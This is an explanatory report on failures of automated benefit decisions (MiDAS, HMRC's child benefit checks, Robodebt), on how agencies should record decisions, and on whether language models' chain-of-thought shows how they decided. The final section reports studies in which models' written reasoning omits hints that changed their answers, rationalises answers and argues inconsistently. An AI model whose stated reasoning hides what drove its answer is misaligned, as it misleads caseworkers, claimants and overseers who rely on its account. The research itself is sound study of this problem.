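MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and opened a case when the two disagreed. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the system issued a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Claimants in the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* also alleged that the system spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of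 the quarter, the same error as Robodebt's but over a shorter period.

Fraud requires intent, which a discrepancy between two records does not establish. Before MiDAS, staff had to consider whether the claimant had lied, misunderstood a question or reported correctly when the employer had not. MiDAS inferred intent from the claimant's answer or silence. A claimant found to have committed fraud could owe a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

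The errors came to light as claimants appealed, lawyers noticed the pattern and, in 2015, a group of them sued. The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone that year. Its own review produced the error rate that people usually quote, 93%. The denominator is 22,427 findings that the system had made without staff, of which 20,965 did not stand up as fraud. A fuller count in 2017 covered October 2013 to August 2015:

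| Type of fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Both rates are for fraud findings, not all unemployment claims, so it would be wrong to say that MiDAS mishandled 93% of its cases. Someone wrongly found to have committed fraud might still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

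The agency refunded about $21 million. In the *Cahoo* case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that claimants could sue individual officials for denying them due process, the right to fair notice and a hearing before the state takes their property. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could also seek damages from the state for violating its constitution. Michigan settled that case for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

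### HMRC's child benefit checks

People who move abroad usually lose their right to child benefit, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that HMRC expected to save £366 million over five years by finding claimants who had moved abroad. HMRC expected to get back about £14 for every £1 spent; the government usually requires at least £3.

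The Home Office matched child benefit records with airlines' passenger data and returned the names of claimants who appeared to have been outside the UK for at least 12 weeks. It had warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived. Airlines send these records before travel, so a parent who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. A parent who flew out and came home by ferry or train could appear never to have returned, as could someone from Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border.

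In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for current UK employment in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll tax records and dropped anyone still working. HMRC removed this check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. It decided this at a working-level workshop, without formally assessing the risk. The matching period had also grown from 12 months to five years, which HMRC noticed only after the expansion had begun.

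HMRC then suspended payment as soon as it opened an enquiry and asked the parent to prove UK residence within a month. Parents who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page form with 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. If the parent did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit.

The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* and the Guardian exposed wrongful suspensions in late October. HMRC says it realised around mid-October that it had to act, yet it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, the most of any week, before stopping at the end of the month. Calls from parents were a better signal than HMRC's general count of child benefit complaints, which had shown no increase. Calls rose from 4% of active enquiries in mid-September to 13% two weeks later, when HMRC had opened fewer than half of the eventual 23,794 cases.

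Published counts of the people affected have changed a great deal. HMRC's first disclosure gave 3,673 claimants up to 31 October, and a Treasury minister then put the number confirmed as eligible at 14,994 by the end of November. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that payments had resumed for 17,048 of the 23,794 by the end of December. That is a count of resumed payments, and some of those claimants may later have failed the enquiry. The National Audit Office's figures, from April 2026, are the latest:

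| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In all, 14,156 claimants, or 59%, were eligible or had evidence of UK employment. The early counts made the scheme look even less accurate because HMRC cleared eligible claimants first. By the end of December, it had finished only about a tenth of the enquiries in which it would find the claimant ineligible.

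The final shares could be too high or too low. HMRC let some parents confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, so it may have cleared a few who lived abroad. The 9,010 may also include people who were eligible but never answered the letter.

HMRC estimates that the expansion has still saved £60 million from these cases, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. It expects the five-year total to remain about the same. The £60 million is roughly £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or four and a half years of payments for one child, so the estimate depends on how long the payments would otherwise have continued.

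HMRC had not yet recalculated the costs, which include checking the payroll records of everyone with an open enquiry, setting up a dedicated telephone team and answering more than 22,500 calls. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It paid only people who could show financial loss or distress, so these figures are a poor measure of harm, although HMRC cites them as a sign that few had cause for complaint.

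The second rollout began in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. HMRC restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and now gives parents at least a month to reply before suspending payments.

### Three causes

Robodebt would have been unlawful even with perfect tax records, because its rule was wrong. HMRC's rule was broadly right, since people who settle abroad usually lose the benefit, but the flight records were poor evidence of who had settled abroad. MiDAS had both problems, because employers' records could be incomplete and no record of earnings could prove intent.

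These errors need different remedies. Better data would have helped many of HMRC's claimants, but it would not have made averaging lawful. A lawyer reviewing HMRC's rule could have approved it without noticing that the records omitted ferries.

All three schemes also reversed the burden of proof by acting on a mismatch and leaving the person to disprove it. An opposition politician quoted in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* complained that families had to "prove their innocence". This made the other faults much more harmful, because someone who is wrongly matched loses their income if the agency suspends payment, but only has to answer a letter if it asks first. Reversing the burden also hid errors, because an agency that treats silence as an admission counts people who have moved house, are ill or cannot find old payslips as successful detections.

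If HMRC had waited another four weeks before stopping payments, families who replied in time would have kept theirs, at little cost to HMRC. The case for stopping payments first is that some people who owe money will ignore a letter, and every week of delay adds to the overpayment. HMRC also pointed to the pilot, in which 61% of the people it contacted were ineligible. But paying all 9,010 ineligible claimants for the extra four weeks would have cost about £1 million if each had one child, or £1.6 million if each had two, at 2026–27 rates. That is less than 3% of the £60 million saving, and HMRC could have tried to recover it.

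### Whether removing staff caused the harm

Robodebt's income averaging could produce a false debt whether software or a person did the calculation, so the common reading of these cases, that governments replaced people with software and the software got it wrong, is at best half right for Robodebt. A caseworker who averages $26,000 over 26 fortnights gets the same $1,000 a fortnight as the software and sends out the same false debt of $5,850. BTW Media, a technology news site, notes that the programme began with a manual phase in 2015 and that later versions involved staff more.

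Staff would have sent fewer of them, though. If each case took three hours, 20,000 notices a week would require 1,600 full-time caseworkers. Slower work limits the damage while complaints and tribunal rulings accumulate. Staff who investigate individual cases may also notice that the debts make no sense, which helps if managers listen to them. The royal commission evidently thought managers had not listened enough, since it recommended proper consultation with frontline staff and better ways for them to report problems.

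In Michigan, findings with some human involvement were wrong about half as often as those the system made alone. Some of this difference may come from the kinds of cases that reached staff. The error rate with human involvement was still 44%, which is far too high for accusations of fraud. A rule that only required a person to take part would have left almost 10,000 wrong findings in place.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making and that staff made every decision to suspend or end a payment. If so, legal safeguards that apply only when no human is meaningfully involved would not have covered the scheme. HMRC had removed one particular check. If staff had carried it out first, at least 5,327 people would probably have kept their payments, but 8,829 eligible claimants would still have lost theirs for a time. The pilot included the check and had experienced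 staff to do it, yet HMRC still suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families, 39% of those it contacted. HMRC treated the pilot as a success because it counted ineligible claims and money saved.

The evidence therefore suggests that the harm came more from the loss of investigation than from the loss of staff. A person adds little by only confirming the software's match, but can add evidence that the match lacks by asking an employer for the dates of a job or checking whether a parent is still on a UK payroll. Software can sometimes do this too. HMRC reinstated 5,327 payments automatically once temporary staff had learned to run a simplified payroll check. If a rule is unlawful, checking individual cases is not enough, and someone with authority has to withdraw the rule.

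### What carries over to language models

None of the three schemes depended on a language model, so they are not evidence of how often language models make mistakes. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the royal commission described Robodebt as a rigid system of business rules. MiDAS also applied fixed rules, and HMRC's scheme matched records and then left the decisions to staff.

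The lessons about evidence and burden of proof still apply. A model that reads HMRC's flight data will find that the parent left and did not return, and may write a clear, convincing letter saying so. The letter does not supply the missing record of a ferry crossing, and its clarity may make the claim harder to question. An agency that uses a model to find discrepancies still needs independent evidence before it stops a payment. It also needs to test again if it changes the staff, the data or the letters after a pilot, since HMRC's 61% figure applied to a procedure that it had already abandoned.

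Australia could sort its debts by whether they relied on averaging, and HMRC could run one payroll check across every open case. An agency could not search for a language model's misreadings this way, because they vary from file to file. It would have to go back to the original documents, and could do so only if it had kept them along with a record of the model's inputs and outputs.

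## What to record for each decision

Keeping the original documents lets an agency find a misreading later, but the agency must also be able to show why it decided each case as it did. Legal rules on giving reasons differ between countries, but the reasons that count are commonly those the decision-maker relied on at the time.

### Reasons from the time of the decision

The American rule is the strictest about timing. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave for it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) follows the rule through two later cases. *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) told courts to review the record that already existed, and to ask the agency to explain further if its account was inadequate. *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020) allowed an agency to expand on its original reasons but not to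 add new ones. The Court wanted to hold agencies accountable for what they had done and to spare people a justification that kept changing.

Suppose a council refuses a claim from Daniel Marsh, the invented housing-benefit claimant, because it thinks he has moved out. It then learns that he still lives there and defends the refusal by saying he earns too much. Under the American rule, the council could explain in more detail why it thought he had moved, but it would have to make a new decision to rely on his earnings.

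EU law imposes a general duty to state reasons. The Court of Justice requires the statement to disclose the institution's reasoning "in a clear and unequivocal fashion", and treats a failure to do so as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. Under Australia's more specific Acts Interpretation Act 1901, written reasons required by another Act must set out the findings on material questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them. Under this rule, the reasons for Daniel's award would have to state that he earns £150 a week and refer to the payslip.

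*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) points out that English administrative law has no general duty to give reasons, although withholding them can sometimes be unlawful and particular legislation can require them. Housing benefit legislation is one example. English courts mostly examine how a public body reached its decision. The decision-maker must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant, must not rely on factual mistakes, and cannot hand the whole decision to someone else. A council therefore needs records of the process even when it doesn't have to give the claimant reasons. Brandes also cites an earlier article by Cobbe, which suggests that officials may need a way to show that they did not simply adopt a program's output.

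All this favours making the record when the council makes the decision. If staff ask a language model six months later why the council reduced Daniel's benefit, the model will write a new explanation from whatever is in the file by then. That explanation may be plausible and even correct, but nobody used it to make the decision in July.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine asylum claims. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains that regulators can use these logs to check whether a system operated as intended. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main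 elements of the decision.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers benefit and asylum systems, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86, because it appears among the Act's remedies rather than its requirements for high-risk systems. The Act does not bind Daniel's council, which is in Britain.

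### Choosing records at each stage

An explanation of a model leaves out much of what can go wrong. HMRC stopped checking payroll records after a working-level workshop, and explaining how its software matched passengers to claimants would not have revealed this. Cobbe and colleagues therefore propose reviewability, which means designing the whole decision process so that others can examine it later. At each step, the organisation asks who will have to account for what happened, to whom, and what information that audience will need.

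They divide the process into four stages. The last column of this table applies them to a council that buys software to read payslips.

| Stage | Steps | Records the council might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The purpose and legal basis; the risks it identified and its response; a contract that lets it inspect the supplier's records |
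| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Sources of the training payslips; accuracy on each common layout, including handwritten payslips |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Instructions to staff; the documents, output and caseworker's changes in each claim; the letter and payment that followed |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who checked which claims, what they found and what changed; what the council gave Daniel and when |

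A council that uses a general-purpose language model depends on its supplier for the records of most of the second stage. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how software had calculated a rental subsidy because a third party owned the system and protected it as intellectual property. A council is in a stronger position if it agrees access to the records before signing the contract than if it first asks for them during an appeal.

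The recorded information should be relevant to its audience, accurate, proportionate to the scrutiny it is likely to face, and comprehensible. A record of everything would be neither proportionate nor comprehensible, because a reviewer with a million log lines may be no better off than one with none. To be accurate, the record must show what staff actually did, which may differ from the official procedure. For example, staff handling the American veterans' blood-pressure claims were following guidance outside the official manual, so the manual alone would have misled a reviewer.

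Reviewability helps an organisation decide where to keep records but leaves their format open. Three papers published in 2026 propose formats for different purposes.

### Three proposals from 2026

Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to keep a trail of events, stored in order, throughout a system's life. Small pieces of code report events such as a test, a release or a change of prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model with each document). People add their own entries when they approve a release, waive a safeguard or vouch for something such as a dataset's licence. Every entry gives the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and installation concerned.

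If payslip errors rose in July, the council could use this trail to find out whether anyone had changed the prompt shortly before, who had approved the change, and what testing had shown. If the prompt had changed on 30 June, the order of events would not prove that the change caused the errors, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. To check, the council would have to run the old and new prompts on the same payslips.

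*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record of a single piece of reasoning, with separate entries for the claim, the evidence, the warrant (the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim), and any objections or missing evidence. In Daniel's case, the claim is that he earns £150 a week, the evidence is one payslip covering four weeks, and the warrant is that those weeks were typical. Writing the warrant down makes it easy to question. The missing evidence might be his payslips for April and May.

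Each record ends with a verdict, such as accept or defer. Under TRACE's main operating rule, a system may not make a lasting change without such a record, and it must never treat an incomplete or unreadable one as acceptance. The verdict concerns only how well the evidence supports the claim. It gives nobody authority to act, so a council could require a caseworker's approval even when the verdict is "accept". Staff correct a record by adding a revision and leaving the original unchanged.

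A language model may fill in these fields. Chang and Chang argue that people and other programs can check a typed field more easily than free text. This is a fair point, but a clearly stated warrant may still be unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

Brandes proposes recording, for each official decision, who had authority, which rule they used, how far the decision extends and how to challenge it.

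| Proposal | What one record covers | Main gap for casework | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | One event in a system's life, such as a release or approval | Why a particular claimant received a particular outcome | Working open-source software, with no study of organisations using it |
| Chang and Chang | One claim and the reasoning for it | Legal authority, how long an outcome lasts, how to challenge it | Worked examples, with no empirical evaluation |
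| Brandes | One decision on a matter that was in doubt | What happened to the system before the decision | Tests on invented records and 25 real statements |

The formats are compatible, and a large agency could use all three. If a council can keep only one for each case, the decision record is the best choice because it includes how to challenge the decision. The council would also need an execution log, since a caseworker cannot be expected to write down which software version was running.

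### Ten questions, answered for one claim

Brandes calls a record sufficient if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. The record must also be true. He derives ten questions by asking what a reader could no longer do if the record left each one unanswered.

The format is for matters that were in some doubt. An ordinary log is enough when applying an agreed rule settles everything, as with the arithmetic in Daniel's claim. But suppose a friend often stays at his flat, so the caseworker, N. Shah, has to judge whether Daniel has a partner under the rules.

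| | Question | Answer for Daniel's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What did someone assert, and who was it? | Daniel claimed as a single person who earns £150 a week. |
| 2 | Why was the matter in doubt? | A friend often stays overnight and might count as his partner. |
| 3 | What material did the decision rest on? | Payslip for 1–28 June; tenancy agreement; note of a call with Daniel on 8 July. |
| 4 | Who or what decided? | N. Shah, who has authority to award benefit. A rules program calculated the amount. |
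| 5 | Which rule applied, and how? | Rules version 12. The friend keeps a home elsewhere and shares no bills, so Shah used the single person's amount of £100. The program then reduced the benefit by £26. |
| 6 | What was the outcome, and how far does it extend? | £154 a week from 6 July, until Daniel's circumstances change or the council revises the award. |
| 7 | What does the outcome not establish? | That Daniel always earns £150, or that he is single for the purposes of other benefits. Shah did not contact his employer. |
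| 8 | What must remain true? | His earnings, rent and household stay the same, and the rules stay in force. |
| 9 | Can someone repeat the decision? | The calculation, yes. Another caseworker might judge the friendship differently. |
| 10 | On what grounds, and where, can he challenge it? | Wrong earnings, household or rule. He can ask the council for reasons or a revision, or appeal, by 10 August. |

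The agencies behind Robodebt and the child benefit checks would have had to admit the gap in their evidence to answer the seventh question honestly. The Home Office had warned HMRC about the limits of flight records, but the procedure did not show the warning to staff who were about to suspend a payment. Including an answer in each record would show them the warning, although they may stop noticing it if it is identical in every case.

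The eighth question is useful after the decision. If the council lists the facts that Daniel's award depends on, it can ask him about them when it reviews his claim, and he knows which changes to report.

### The technical fields

The ten answers are for a person to read. An engineer or auditor also needs to know what the software did, and most of this can come straight from the execution log.

| Field | Entry for Daniel's claim | What the council can do with it |
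|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Extraction model 4.2; the supplier's release number; settings that control random variation | Find every claim that a faulty version read |
| Prompt version | Payslip prompt 9 | See whether errors began when someone changed the instructions |
| Rule version | Version 12 | Repeat the calculation, or find everyone affected by an unlawful rule |
| Documents read | Payslip, all pages; tenancy agreement, pages 1–4 of 12 | Discover evidence that the model never received |
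| Output and human edits | Model: £600, four weeks. Shah: no change | Compare what the model produced with what the caseworker adopted |
| Timestamps | Extraction, 3 July, 10:42; Shah opened the payslip, 10 July, 13:50; decision, 14:05 | Put events in order, and check that the record dates from the decision |

The council should record the exact release of the model, because a product name such as "the council's assistant" is not enough to identify it. Ojewale and colleagues note that suppliers may keep patching or retraining a model after an organisation has adopted it. The council should also keep the output itself, because a second run of the same release may produce different text, and the supplier may have withdrawn that release. The record should include whatever else shaped the output, such as the passages that a search tool supplied to the model.

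It should also store the model's output and the caseworker's version separately. If Shah corrects "two weeks" to "four weeks" and the system overwrites the first value, the council loses its evidence that the model made a mistake and that Shah did more than approve what was on the screen. One of Brandes's invented records similarly lists a model's suggestion as evidence, then names the person who decided and the policy that person applied. His format has no category for a model's output, so he had to enter the suggestion as a system event. He says a later version should add that category.

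### What automatic checks can catch

A computer can check whether a record follows a schema, a formal description of the fields a record must contain and the type of value each can hold. To test how many faults this check finds, Brandes invented three records, about a label in a dataset, permission to publish an image and a change to a clinical trial's registry entry. He then made 164 copies of them, each with one fault.

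Schema validation rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required property and none of the other 113. It accepted copies that left an important answer empty, lacked a field needed for that type of decision, or contained contradictory fields. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Three further checks caught the remaining faults, for example by rejecting evidence dated after the decision or a record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

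Brandes designed the schema, records, faults and checks alone. He acknowledges that the result follows from how he built them, so 51 out of 164 doesn't indicate how often validation would catch mistakes in real casework. It does show that passing validation can mean very little. A council could fairly easily tighten its schema to reject blank answers, but staff could still enter "not applicable" in a compulsory field.

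The format's five example records have this problem. Each covers a different subject, but all have the same text about how to challenge the decision, and all pass every check. A program can detect this repetition only by comparing records, so the council could search for answers that appear word for word in hundreds of claims and ask caseworkers whether they fit.

Brandes also examined 25 real statements from 25 online platforms, taken from the European Commission's public database. EU law requires these platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. Each statement identified who had decided and what restriction applied. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. One platform had filled the compulsory field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". None of the statements included a way to challenge the decision.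 Users may still have received this information, because the law requires it in the notice sent to them, but the public database has no field for it.

The sample is very small. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, with no second human coder. Content moderation differs from benefits, where a caseworker usually has more evidence and more time. The finding that a field for reasons does not always contain one probably still applies to a busy benefits office.

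### How a complete record can be false

An agency can make a log tamper-evident, meaning that later changes leave a trace. A common way is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from some data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. Each entry's code depends on the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone edits Daniel's entry in September, its hash will no longer match the one stored in July. An auditor can recalculate the chain to find the first mismatch.

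A person who controls the whole log can hide an edit by recalculating every later hash. They can also delete the newest entries, because the shorter chain is still consistent. Ojewale and colleagues describe recalculation as a way to detect a shortened log, but this works only if someone else holds a copy of the latest hash. They also suggest adding digital signatures or lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service. A council could send the latest hash to its external auditor every night.

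Even a perfectly protected log preserves whatever people first entered. If Shah records "compared the payslip with the extracted figure" without opening the payslip, the chain protects a false statement. As an example, Brandes rewrote one of his records so that a dissenting vote became agreement and a divided decision became unanimous. The false version passed all four checks and read well. Any check that looks only at the record would have this weakness, because a true record and a false one can have the same form.

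Detecting the falsehood requires evidence from another source, preferably a system the decision-maker cannot edit. For Shah's entry, this could be the document viewer's log, which would show whether anyone opened the payslip. For the pay period, it could be the employer or Daniel's own copy of the payslip.

A true record of a wrong decision is much more useful. Brandes also wrote an accurate record of a decision in which the system had misapplied its rule, and a reader could find the mistake by applying the rule to the listed evidence. Similarly, Daniel's adviser can spot the unlawful policy on earnings disregards if the record includes it. If someone has edited the policy out, the adviser sees only a slightly lower award.

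### Storage, privacy and access

Storing the records of individual claims is cheap. If a council handled 10,000 claims a year, each with 5 megabytes of scanned documents and 100 kilobytes of text records, it would need 50 gigabytes for the scans and one gigabyte for the text, which would fit on a memory card. Logging every operation of a large system can produce millions of entries, and then the main expense is protecting and searching them.

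Staff time is likely to cost more. If writing the decision record takes three minutes, the saving in the earlier interview-summary example falls from 15.9 minutes to 12.9, and the undetected error rate that would cancel the saving falls from 2.7% to 2.2%. This is a good reason to fill in the technical fields automatically and leave the caseworker only the questions that need judgement. Better records might also recover some of that time by making mistakes quicker to correct.

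Agencies should keep the records for as long as someone might need them, which under Robodebt was more than five years. An agency that can reclaim money after six years should keep the evidence for its decisions at least that long. If it has deleted the evidence, it should not expect the claimant to supply it.

Keeping records for longer also puts people's privacy at greater risk. A record of Daniel's claim contains his pay, his address and a note about who sleeps at his flat. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing hashes or redacted summaries in the main trail, with links to fuller records that fewer people can open. The council can then also delete the note about Daniel's friend without breaking the chain.

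Hashes only partly solve either problem. A hash of a weekly wage hides almost nothing, since anyone can calculate the hashes of all plausible wages and look for a match. After the council deletes a payslip, it can still use the hash to recognise an exact copy of the file, but not a new photograph of the same payslip. The council should therefore keep the original for as long as the decision can be challenged.

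Cobbe and colleagues recommend logging who opens the records, when and why. They also warn that such records could interest the police or surveillance programmes, which is a reason to collect only what a later review is likely to need.

Claimants need access in a form they can use. Daniel's letter could give him the outcome, the main facts, the rule and how to challenge the decision, and he could request the complete decision record and the documents. His adviser might also want the rule trace. Few people will want the execution log, but a claimant who suspects that the software never received page five of an agreement should be able to check it. The council may first have to remove other people's details, such as the friend's address.

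### How staff respond to record-keeping

Duties to keep records also change how people work. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful.

But 23 said employees had resisted or tried to evade record-keeping. One described people making mass changes so their figures met performance targets, then reversing them after the audit. Another said staff who were less confident with technology tended to avoid the process, which calls for training more than discipline.

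Chappidi and colleagues also list ways staff might distort records, such as delaying entries, describing events favourably or falsifying records. The list describes what can happen in general, although Brandes cites it as what respondents reported. The mass edits are the only clear case of altered records that Chappidi and colleagues quote. The respondents came from 21 countries through an online recruitment service. Many worked in commerce, finance or professional services, and most had no more than five years' experience. The survey therefore cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is among benefit caseworkers.

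It does suggest where the pressure comes from. Respondents most often said that their organisations kept records to monitor or improve a system's performance. When managers use the same records to judge individuals, staff have a reason to make the records look good. Chappidi and colleagues describe Amazon office workers who swiped their attendance cards and went straight home. Amazon then began to require a minimum stay of two hours. If a council sets a target for how long caseworkers keep a payslip open, some will leave it open without reading it.

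The council will get more honest records if it separates them from individual targets and lets caseworkers write "I did not check this" without being penalised. Such an entry shows the next reader what still needs checking. The council can also keep earlier versions of every entry, so that edits made just before an audit and reversed soon afterwards remain visible.

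## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it decided

An agency that keeps a language model's output may be able to keep its chain of thought too. This text may be the best available evidence of why the model gave its answer, but that depends on how faithfully it reflects the process that produced the answer. A chain of thought can be useful and correct without being faithful in this sense.

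Daniel's file contains the line "The total is £600 and the period runs from 1 to 28 June, so weekly pay is £150." A caseworker can check this against the payslip in seconds and find it correct. But if the file also holds an old letter from his employer that gives his pay as £150 a week, the model may have taken the figure from there. In that case, the line describes a calculation that did not produce the answer. Nobody loses money this time, but if Daniel later gets a rise and the letter stays in the file, the model may return £150 again, perhaps misquoting the total to match.

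This can happen because a model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, and calculates each from all the text before it, including the instructions, the case file and the reasoning so far. Any detail in the case file can therefore affect the answer directly, even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) points out that the reasoning coming before the answer does not show that it caused the answer.

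A model's written reasoning may rationalise an answer that the model had in effect already reached, or leave out something that influenced that answer. It may also contain a mistake that has no effect. Barez and colleagues, in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), give the example of a model working out whether the product of the two smallest prime numbers is greater than their sum. The written steps give the sum of 2 and 3 as 23, but then compare 6 with 5 and reach the right answer, so the 5 cannot have come from the written steps.

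### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, so the most common test introduces a cause they know. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers for which it does.

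Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models of the time rarely mentioned the planted hint. The best-known figures come from Chen, Benton and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which tested two models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the 2025 study used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and improperly obtained information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out was, on average, longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a caseworker should not assume that longer reasoning gives a fuller account of how the model decided.

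Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did, so a council cannot assume that a bigger model gives a fuller account of how it decided.

These percentages also depend heavily on how the traces are marked. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young used three methods to mark 10,276 traces in which a hint had changed the answer. A keyword search rated 74.4% of them faithful. The same search, backed by a panel of three language models, gave 82.6%, and a separate language model gave 69.7%. For hints that stated someone's opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and the separate model 53.9%.

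Most of that gap comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. A trace might read "the professor suggests B, but let me work it out", followed by an argument that happens to arrive at B. The panel method would usually count this as an acknowledgement. The separate model was told to count it only if the hint served as a reason for the answer. A figure such as 39% therefore means little without the marking rule, and ranking models by figures from different studies is unsafe.

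Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test itself. They show that a hint can act through the reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. For instance, a hint might lead the model to write down a relevant fact it would otherwise have missed, and that fact might change the answer. The trace would be incomplete, but the steps in it would be real. They argue that a missing mention does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, though they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. An incomplete account can still be a serious problem for a public body. If someone's nationality led a model to look harder for inconsistencies in their file, the treatment could be unequal even if the inconsistencies were real.

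### Changing the reasoning

A second set of tests changes the written reasoning but not the question. Lanham and colleagues developed these tests in 2023, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes the four main versions. The table applies them to Daniel's payslip.

| Test | What the researcher does | Result that suggests the text mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning after "The total is £600" and forces an answer | The model no longer gives £150 |
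| Adding a mistake | Changes "28 June" to "14 June" and lets the model continue | The answer becomes £300 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part, keeping its meaning, and lets the model continue | The answer stays at £150 |
| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with a row of dots | The model no longer gives £150 |

A changed answer means the opposite in the paraphrasing test from what it means in the other tests. If rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning changes the answer, the exact wording affected the answer in a way that a reader cannot see.

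The results are hard to interpret because a model that still answers £150 after someone changes the date may have ignored its own reasoning, or it may have rechecked the payslip and corrected the error, as a council would want. A capable model also doesn't need written steps for an easy sum, so missing steps won't affect its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) found that accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in a score based on Lanham and colleagues' method. A test meant to measure the honesty of models' explanations may therefore have largely measured how well they answered the questions.

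If a model's answer changes whenever its written reasoning does, the reasoning contributed to the answer, but factors missing from the reasoning may have contributed too.

### Comparing answers to related questions

Planted hints and edited reasoning are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. They put 4,834 pairs of questions to 15 models, ten times each. The two questions in each pair reversed the same comparison, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, so one answer had to be yes and the other no.

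One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the river is not south of the salt flat, reasoning that they are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, arguing that "south of" means little between continents. It got this second question wrong in 126 of 200 attempts. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it persuasive, but a model applying a consistent rule would not produce both.

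Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors fitted a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. A more innocent explanation would be that different wording led the models to recall different facts, but for the typical model with enough cases to analyse, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same in 18% of the unfaithful pairs.

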